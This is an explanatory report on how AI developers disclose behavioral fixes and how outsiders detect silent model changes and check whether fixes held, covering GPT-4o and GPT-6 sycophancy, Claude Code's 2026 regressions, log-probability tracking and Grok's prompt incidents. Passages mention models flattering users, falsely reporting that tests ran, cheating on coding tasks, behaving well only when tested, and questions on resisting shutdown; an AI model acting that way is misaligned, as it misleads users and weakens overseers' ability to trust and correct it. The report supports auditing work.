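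Some entries name the flaw. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" and gave examples such as "You'll never believe…". This fix wasn't silent, because the entry gives the model, the date and a recognizable habit. The flaw was also a mild annoyance, which a company can describe without much embarrassment.

OpenAI has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. A June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed several, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The later entries about tone and style list none. Some of the longer announcements they link to may cover limitations, but OpenAI promised to explain them when announcing the update.

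On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 in chat mode to shorten responses and "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's notices. The update covers people on the Free and Go plans and those who aren't signed in. For the paid Plus and Pro plans, it changes only the backup model that takes over when a user reaches the message limit.

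This time OpenAI named the flaw, the same one that had caused so much trouble in 2025. But OpenAI's notice covers only where the fix applies, not where the flaw existed. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro didn't change, so it may never have had the flaw, or it may still have it. CVE records can distinguish these cases by marking a version as affected or unaffected.

The notice also doesn't include the date when the flattery began. OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT release notes* help narrow it down, because they list October 8 as the date GPT-6 would start reaching Free and Go users. If the flaw was there from the beginning, those users had it for about three weeks. That page doesn't include the October 29 fix, however, and Releasebot's copy of the model notes doesn't include the October launch in chat mode, so readers need both sets of notes to find both dates.

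Before GPT-6 reached chat mode, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise. Without a published measurement, readers can't judge how common flattery was before or after the October update.

OpenAI's record since May 2025 is mixed. It announces many more small changes in behavior than it would if it only wanted to publicize launches, but it left at least two out of its model release notes and seldom lists limitations. Those two are known because OpenAI later wrote about them, and readers can't tell from the release notes how many other changes it never mentioned.

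### Claude Code in early 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 account of problems with Claude Code, its programming assistant, contains much more of the information an advisory would include. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models and gave start and end dates for each. The models' weights and the API had not changed.

Anthropic disclosed the first change to users. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained why in a message inside the program. In its tests, medium effort had made the assistant slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. On April 7, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the higher default.

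Anthropic had already introduced a second problem on March 26, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, the bug deleted the reasoning behind that task too. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Users noticed forgetfulness and odd decisions, and some complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic thinks the same bug caused the faster usage, because deleting the reasoning stopped the software from reusing work stored from previous requests.

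Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10 in version 2.1.101.

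Users also investigated the problems themselves. *Mystery solved*, a reposted news article, describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, who examined 6,852 Claude Code session files with more than 234,000 tool calls. The article reports that such analyses added to the controversy in early April. Anthropic later said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

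Anthropic made the third change, the system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers, on April 16, after it had fixed the first two. It removed the instruction on April 20 in version 2.1.116. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worse at coding. Anthropic has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, to limit model-specific changes to the model concerned.

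Anthropic published the full account on April 23 and reset all subscribers' usage limits. Willison said the account confirmed that the complaints of the previous two months had been "grounded in real problems".

The dates are useful even after the fixes. A programmer who left a session idle over a long lunch on April 2 and came back to a forgetful assistant now has a probable explanation and can recheck the code it wrote that afternoon. Before April 23, they might have blamed the model, their own instructions or bad luck.

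Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and new tools to make those changes easier to review. It also set up an account on X to explain product decisions. It did not promise to publish every change to the prompt, so a future instruction that made the assistant worse could still go unannounced until somebody complained.

### Three fixes in the form of an advisory

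Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic filed an advisory, so the entries for their cases below come from the companies' own accounts. The third case, included for comparison, is the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log. The public knows about that fix mainly because Pistachio, which had reported the problem, noticed that Copilot's behavior had changed and wrote about it. This case isn't a perfect match for the other two, since the fault may have been in the software around the model, but fixes that only users noticed rarely leave enough evidence to fill in a table.

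| Field | GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | Copilot's audit log, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude Code, Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Affected version | **Missing:** no snapshot name, only "the April 25th model update" | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 for all three changes, and Opus 4.7 for the prompt; first affected program versions **missing** | **Missing** |
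| Start of the flaw | April 24–25 for the worst flattery; earlier versions also flattered | March 4, March 26 and April 16 | **Missing:** another researcher found it about a year before Pistachio |
| Fixed version | **Missing:** "previous" version, with conflicting outside accounts of which one | 2.1.101 for the bug and 2.1.116 for the prompt; **missing** for reasoning effort | **Missing** |
| Date of the fix | April 27 for the prompt; April 28–29 for the rollback | April 7, April 10 and April 20 | Behavior changed by July 10; Microsoft planned a full fix for August 17 |
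| Cause | Early assessment only | Given for all three changes | **Missing** |
| How often or how badly it occurred | **Missing** | A 3% drop on one test for the prompt; **missing** for the other two | **Missing** |
| Developer's public explanation | April 29 and May 2 | April 23 | **Missing:** Microsoft had no plans to tell customers |
| Public identifier | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |

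The Claude Code column is the fullest, partly because Claude Code is installed software with version numbers, so Anthropic could name the releases that contained two of the fixes. ChatGPT users have no comparable number to check. Dates can partly replace version numbers, but only if the developer publishes both start and end dates and everyone gets the change at about the same time.

OpenAI has not named the GPT-4o version it restored, and the version determines how much of the flattery the rollback removed. OpenAI could settle the conflict between the outside accounts by publishing the snapshot name.

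None of the three cases has a useful measure of how common the flaw was in real conversations. Anthropic's 3% figure comes from one evaluation of coding performance and can't be converted into a number of bad answers. An estimate such as "one response in twenty between these dates" would better help users decide how much old work to recheck.

### Which flaws get a postmortem

Postmortems are the best source for dates and causes, but they are a biased sample of fixes. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery after days of mockery from users, and Anthropic explained Claude Code's problems after weeks of complaints. OpenAI explained the goblins after its odd instruction to Codex became public. In each case, people were already asking what had happened, and the company had something to gain by answering.

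A company can publish much less about a flaw when it catches the flaw before users do. OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem with o4-mini in June 2025, and the release notes cover it in a single sentence. OpenAI may have had little more to report, since the version had been in use for less than a week, but without public complaints it also faced less pressure to explain.

Suppose a developer fixes 100 behavioral flaws in a year and the public notices 10 of them. The developer writes postmortems for 5 of those 10 and for 2 of the other 90. The flaws the public noticed are then the subject of 71% of the postmortems, though they were only 10% of the flaws fixed. The real numbers could be very different, but the published record will overrepresent flaws the public noticed whenever complaints make a postmortem more likely.

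Because of this bias, the cases developers publish may also be a poor guide to how quickly they usually fix flaws. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within five days, while huge numbers of people were complaining about it. A flaw that affects only a few users, or that users don't recognize, might last for months. Developers may never fix some of these flaws, so the lack of a postmortem doesn't imply a silent fix.

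Ordinary security advisories depend less on public complaints, because a flaw can be reported privately and the public may first hear of it from the advisory. Behavioral flaws have no such routine, and those that users find hardest to notice are the least likely to cause an outcry. Users can easily see that a chatbot is overpraising a bad idea, but a programmer who trusts an assistant's false report that it ran the tests may never learn that it didn't.

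## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same prompts at different times and comparing the responses. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently, so testers have to work out how much difference chance alone would produce.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

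*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks, including 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March snapshot's unedited answers but only 10% of the June snapshot's.

Formatting explains the drop. The June snapshot put triple quotes around its code, probably to display it neatly in a chat window, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues had removed the extra text, the June snapshot solved 70% of the problems, while the March one still solved 52%. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, even though it was worse at following the instruction to write only code. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, had objected that the researchers never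 checked whether the code was correct. It also argues more generally that a model's behavior can change a lot without any loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions twice to each of two GPT-3.5 snapshots. The second time, 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June snapshot's. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain. OpenAI offered the snapshots separately, so the study didn't uncover a secret change.

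### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a formal test for such differences. A tester might collect ten responses to each of 25 prompts this month and do the same next month. The test compares the responses in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If responses from the same month match noticeably more closely than responses from different months, the model has probably changed.

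In simulations with about ten responses per prompt, the test detected alterations such as compressed weights a median of 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 *endpoints*, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. All supposedly served Meta's Llama models, but the responses from 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

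Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they can only compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This test can miss many changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%.

### Log probability tracking

A model assigns a probability to every possible token before one is selected, but the response text shows only the selected tokens. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These log probabilities can reveal changes to the model that are much too small to alter the text.

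Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this information to test a model with one very short prompt:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these. Repeat the request several times.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each candidate's log probability over the earlier responses, and again over the later ones. If a candidate is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response instead.
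4. Find the absolute difference between each candidate's two averages, then average these differences over all the candidates.

If the earlier averages are a₁, a₂, … aₙ and the later ones are b₁, b₂, … bₙ, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The test prompt doesn't need to be related to the suspected change. Further training usually alters weights throughout the model, so correcting its medical advice will probably also shift its response to an unrelated prompt such as "x".

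Here is a made-up example with four responses on each day and only two candidate tokens, "Hello" and "It":

| Day and token | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Monday, "It" | −1.60 | −1.58 | −1.62 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Tuesday, "Hello" | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Tuesday, "It" | −1.40 | −1.42 | −1.38 | −1.40 | −1.40 |

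The probability of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 55%, and the probability of "It" rose from about 20% to 25%. Their average log probabilities changed by 0.10 and 0.20, so S, the mean of the two changes, is 0.15.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could easily have produced this result. If the model hadn't changed, it would make no difference which responses came from Monday and which from Tuesday, so the tester can shuffle the days and recalculate S. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. The real division and the same division with the days swapped both give an S of 0.15 or more, and no others do. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester would conclude that the model had changed. With more responses there are too many divisions to list, so Chauvin and colleagues use a random sample of them.

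To find out how small a change the method could detect, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They gave some versions a little more training, in some cases a single step on a single example. In others they removed some of the weights or added random noise. They then compared their method with model equality testing and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge:

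| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy figure is the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a higher score than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

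Log probability tracking is far cheaper, but its advantage in accuracy over the algebra quiz is less certain because the two methods' margins of error overlap. It was clearly better at detecting very small changes of some kinds. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the quiz required the removal of one in 16 and model equality testing required half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that changes the weights very little.

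### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The method is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues could send a request every hour to each of 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses.

Applying the 5% threshold every hour would have caused about 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. Each hour they compared an endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Under this rule, they would not have reported the change in the Monday and Tuesday example, which had an S of 0.15.

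They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two may be duplicates, because they also appeared on paid endpoints for the same models. All but three of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect the published weights to stay the same. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, had nine changes on 14 endpoints, and GPT-4o had one on Microsoft's Azure service.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore have good statistical evidence that something changed, but almost no confirmation of what it was.

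The other 160 endpoints, including all 19 of OpenAI's, showed no change large enough to count. This is evidence against the claim that every model drifts once it is in use. The observation time for OpenAI's endpoints added up to 6.9 years. The average rate across all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, would have produced about six changes in that time. If changes happened independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's API models therefore seem to have been more stable than most, although the strict rule could have missed smaller changes.

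*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception from the following year. The experiment used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of OpenAI's dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed, as an evaluator. A measure of its influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is much too large to be chance, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce scores of exactly zero. The result is worth following up, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the snapshot.

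### False alarms from hardware and batching

An unchanged model's log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Providers process many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. Different batch sizes can make the hardware add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Identical requests may also go to different kinds of chip. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

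Averaging and shuffling handle fluctuations that are similar before and after a suspected change. They don't help if a provider moves a model to new chips or installs new software, since either can shift the averages permanently. Different software can also skew the results of model equality testing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large differences between copies of the same model, even when a reputable provider was hosting it.

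Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count changes in hardware and software, because these can affect users' results. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. But a harmless move to new chips is a false alarm for someone trying to date the repair of a behavioral flaw.

Watching several models from the same provider can help distinguish a correction to one model's behavior from a change in hardware or software. If all the models shift within the same hour, new hardware or software is the more likely cause, though the provider could also have updated several models at once.

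### Endpoints that return no probabilities

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Providers can also make testing harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

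*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the model's output text. It sets the randomness setting to zero, at which a model normally gives the same first token every time. It then looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are so close in probability that the response still varies. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

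Suppose a tester has found five prompts for which the model is equally likely to output either of two tokens, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times for any one prompt, but only a one-in-1,024 chance of doing so for all five, so that result would strongly suggest a change.

On a similar benchmark of altered models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 per year. It also found eight changes during 23 days of use on 53 commercial endpoints. One of these matches a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model on January 29, 2026. Testers therefore need to check a provider's announcements before calling a change undisclosed.

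Border inputs don't work for every model. The researchers looked for them on 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78%. They couldn't use the method on two endpoints where the provider hid the model's reasoning, because they couldn't see the first token the model produced. Their price limit also excluded many of the more expensive models.

### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

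None of these methods can show whether a model has become more honest or more dangerous. Kaplan (2026) tries to measure such changes directly in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access than its task requires, and 30 about whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Another model rephrased each question in six ways, giving 180 prompts on each subject. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a standard safety test. A separate AI model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

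Before looking for drift, Kaplan checked how much the results varied when nothing had changed. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered all the self-interest prompts twice. The two results typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected at a 5% false-alarm rate. Most of the variation came from the tested models rather than the AI classifier.

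The smallest drift the test can detect, which Kaplan defines as the change it would detect 80% of the time, depends on the model. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, when it reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning stage. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

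Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by training both models on medical advice. Some of the advice was subtly harmful, and the share varied from none to all of it. The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
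| Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed almost unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers when 75% of the advice was harmful. Measurements of the model's internal activity also showed that the training had changed it. In a separate experiment, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at 75% from about 21 points to 5.

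A tester needs to keep the model's reasoning setting the same across tests and record it. If a provider turned reasoning off to save money, the model could seem to have developed a new flaw even though its weights hadn't changed. Turning reasoning on could also make an existing flaw seem fixed.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, within the margin of error, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. Someone looking for a repaired flaw should therefore test for that flaw specifically.

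Kaplan's results are good evidence that a careful behavioral test can measure drift in small open-weight models that someone has deliberately altered. Kaplan didn't test closed models or changes made by providers, and the main experiments didn't cover sycophancy. The servers alone caused differences of up to about three points, so a test of a hosted model would have to allow for those.

### What a detected change leaves unknown

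A monitor may show when a model's behavior changed but not why. The developer may have made the model less flattering, compressed its weights to save money or moved it to new servers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or removes the model behind the name. The model's response doesn't reveal that either has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that updated safety policies and ordinary randomness can also explain a change in behavior.

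Testers can narrow down the possibilities by combining methods. If the provider's terms of service allow it, they could check log probabilities every hour and run a longer behavioral test every week. If the hourly checks detected a change on Tuesday and the next weekly test found much less flattery, Tuesday's change would be the likely cause. They would need to have started the weekly tests before the change, because they can't test a version the provider has replaced.

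Outside testers who find that a model flatters users less still wouldn't know whether the developer meant to correct the flattery. The improvement might be a side effect of training for shorter answers, for example. Only the developer's records or statements could show that the change was deliberate.

Chatbots are harder to monitor than APIs because an ordinary user can't request log probabilities or remove the system prompt, and two users may get different versions during a trial. Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models through Anthropic's web interface, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one database task passed every check one day and failed one the next day. They took this as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure, but the evidence is weak because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

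Monitoring a model through its API can miss changes to the chatbot that the public uses. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025. xAI attributed two of these changes to rogue employees and one to a bad update. An API monitor would have missed any change that affected only the prompt on X, along with any later correction.

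## Whether a fix held and whether the flaw returned

A monitor can show that a model changed on a particular date. To find out whether the change removed a given flaw, someone has to measure how often the flaw occurred before and after that date, and keep measuring in case it returns.

### How many replies a check takes

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes tells users that it has run their tests when it hasn't, and the developer announces a fix. To check the fix, a tester needs a definition of a false report that two people would apply the same way, a fixed set of prompts, and the exact names of the old and new versions. The tester then compares how often each version makes a false report. Any later update could undo the fix, so the tester has to repeat the test periodically.

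Because replies vary by chance, a few good ones are weak evidence that a flaw was fixed. If 2% of replies contain a false report, the chance that n independent replies contain none is 0.98ⁿ, so a tester needs 149 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. If the developer had fixed nothing, someone who tried 20 prompts would still have a 67% chance of seeing no false reports.

By the same formula, if n replies contain no false reports, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean replies, the assistant might still make a false report once in every 100. A developer needs about 3,000 clean replies to claim a rate below one in 1,000.

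It takes many more replies to show that a rare flaw has become rarer. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the expected size, and keep the usual 5% threshold for significance. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of replies needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Checking for a fall from 2% to 0.5% takes about 860 replies per version. The tester would expect roughly 17 false reports from the old version and 4 from the new one. Common flaws take far fewer replies, about 45 per version for a fall from 20% to 2%.

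All these numbers are correct only if each reply is independent evidence, and replies aren't independent when the tester asks the same thing in several ways. Kaplan, whose drift test words each question six ways, treats the question as the unit of evidence because answers to different wordings tend to agree. If the correlation between those answers were 0.5, six of them would provide less evidence than two independent replies, and the tester would need about 3,000 replies per version instead of 860.

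Testers can regain some of that precision by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers to each one. They should also use the same AI judge for both versions. As Kaplan points out, the judge's consistent biases then cancel out, unless the judge can't detect that kind of change at all.

People may also think a flaw has returned when it hasn't. Suppose the fix worked and the rate of false reports is now 0.5%. In a new batch of 149 replies, the chance of at least one false report is still 53%. A screenshot of one false report, posted a month after the fix, is therefore weak evidence that the flaw has returned. To show that the rate has gone back up, a tester needs another large sample.

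### When the old version is gone

If nobody measured the old version while it was available, outsiders can't compare it with the new one later. If a tester gets four false reports in 860 replies from the new version, the true rate is probably between 0.1% and 1.2%, but the tester still can't tell whether the developer lowered the rate, left it unchanged or raised it.

Because OpenAI hadn't tested for sycophancy before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had no earlier rate to compare with the restored version's. It could still have tested the flattering version internally after withdrawing it, if it had kept the weights. Outsiders had conversations that users had saved, but people tend to share the most absurd examples, which don't show how common the flattery was.

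In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (May 8, 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that OpenAI should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but he also wondered what those tests would have shown. The April version was no longer in ChatGPT by then, so a new test couldn't show how much the flattery had decreased.

Adler had also warned, in comments to Fortune (2025), that a fix might teach a model to flatter people only when the flattery isn't obvious. A check based on obvious cases, such as lavish praise for a ridiculous business plan, would then wrongly show that the fix had worked.

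Some experimental evidence supports this worry, though it doesn't come from sycophancy. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then behaved badly in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent. A check therefore needs to include some situations unlike those in the developer's repair training. Even that may not be enough, because some models can recognize a test and may behave differently during it.

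### One model name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) could compare two versions of GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* because the earlier one had already been tested on SpiralBench. This benchmark measures whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. The AI model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user, and the chatbot replies 20 times. One conversation opens with a user who has slept for two hours and believes that the elevators are responding to their thoughts.

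Another AI model grades each reply. It checks for negative behaviors, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the ratings add up to a score for the reply.

SpiralBench tested the model offered as gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues tested the model under the same name in early October, using 14 of the benchmark's 30 opening messages. In August, the score for negative behaviors was roughly ten times the score for positive ones. In October, the positive score was higher, by what Kirgis and colleagues describe as a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both months, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test probably doesn't explain the reversal.

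According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using. The change to the model behind the alias may not have been silent, since OpenAI announced an update that October to help GPT-5 recognize distress. The October test found many calming replies and suggestions to seek help, but the alias doesn't identify the snapshot tested, so the results can't show whether the update produced them.

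The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The comparison between months relies on the AI grader. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their average scores were 5.05 for positive behaviors and 1.95 for negative ones, a ratio of only 2.6 to 1. Each month's result comes from just 14 conversations. Only the opening messages were identical. Kimi K2 wrote the rest in response to the chatbot, so a small difference in an early reply could change the rest of the conversation.

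Kirgis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT itself, which few researchers do because it is slow. Research assistants pasted each of Kimi K2's messages into the chat window by hand. The table gives some of the average scores per reply from the human graders:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
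| Escalating the drama | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

In the API, GPT-5 scored 75 times as high as GPT-4o for suggesting help, but in ChatGPT the two models scored almost the same. Testers should therefore check a fix in the product people use, even when the developer says the API model is the same.

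Test length also matters. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o suggested help most often around the fourth reply and less often after that, while GPT-5 rarely suggested it at first but did so increasingly as the conversation went on. A four-reply test would have made GPT-4o look better, although a user who is becoming more deluded probably needs help more at the end.

Sycophancy in ChatGPT fell by about half between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The difference of 0.88 is almost three times its standard error of about 0.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether this counts as a successful fix depends on how much sycophancy is acceptable. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance per reply, and it flattered the simulated user more than it disagreed with them. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of any one repair, because GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways.

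The graders often disagreed about what counted as flattery. The correlation between the two research assistants' scores was 0.68 for suggesting help but only 0.21 for sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues' main results held whichever grader they used, so the disagreement doesn't undermine a large difference like this one. But it would make a smaller improvement hard to confirm, and two honest testers could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether a fix had held.

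### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

Even a well-measured flaw is hard to track if people can't agree on whether a later failure comes from the same flaw. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had public failures in February, May and July 2025, and xAI traced each one to the system prompt.

In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions this episode in its report on the next one.

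On May 14, Grok began posting about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In a statement that IT-Online quotes, the company said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change had caused this, so it wasn't clear how many flaws the company had fixed.

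xAI promised three remedies in May. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI's GitHub page lists the resulting collection, which covers both the chat assistant and the bot that replies to posts on X.

On July 8, the Grok bot on X posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, looked for a cause in the published prompts. His best guess was a pair of instructions, one of which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. A few days later, xAI reported that it had run experiments on the prompt to find the lines responsible, and it blamed different ones. Those lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and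 that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

xAI had started publishing its prompts so that the public could review every change, but Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published versions. Anyone who relied on them in July would have been examining the wrong text. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

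Within a week, xAI had two more problems to fix, this time in the new Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the viral jokes about July 8 and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The company added instructions against both behaviors and published the edits. It later added "even when asked" to the instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Outsiders can see from the published history that the first wording needed another revision, but not how often it had failed.

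These were several flaws if counted by cause. The CVE rules recommend separate numbers for vulnerabilities that a developer can fix independently, and removing the May instruction wouldn't have prevented the July posts. The first "MechaHitler" episode came from instructions and the second from a web search, but a user who saw the name twice in one week could reasonably have thought that xAI's first fix had failed.

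The February and May incidents look more like a recurrence, but of a weakness in xAI's procedures. xAI said that in both cases someone changed the prompt without proper approval, and that the person responsible in May got around its existing review process. A public record of what xAI changed after February would have helped outsiders judge whether a fix had failed or the company had never made one.

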